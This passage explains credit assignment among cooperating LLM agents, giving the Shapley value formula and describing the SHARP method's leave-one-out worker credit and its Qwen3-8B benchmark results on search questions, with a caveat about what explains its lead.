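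$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{N}\setminus\{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{m\}) - v(S)\big).$$

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) notes that this is the only rule under which credits add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal credit, and agents that contribute nothing get none. But the rule requires a score for every subset of the agents, each averaged over several rollouts.

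SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), is named after the Shapley value but uses an approximation that needs less computation. It trains a planner that assigns subtasks to workers, and credits each worker with the change in the final reward when that worker alone is removed. This is the calculation that gave 54 points instead of 18. The planner gets a share of the workers' average positive credit, and every agent also receives the final reward and a reward for valid tool calls.

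With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6 on four sets of search questions. A similar team trained with one shared reward averaged 30.8, a single agent trained with GRPO 27.9, and an untrained team 26.3. SHARP's 1.8-point lead over the shared-reward team includes the effect of rewarding valid tool calls, so credit for individual workers may account for only part of it.
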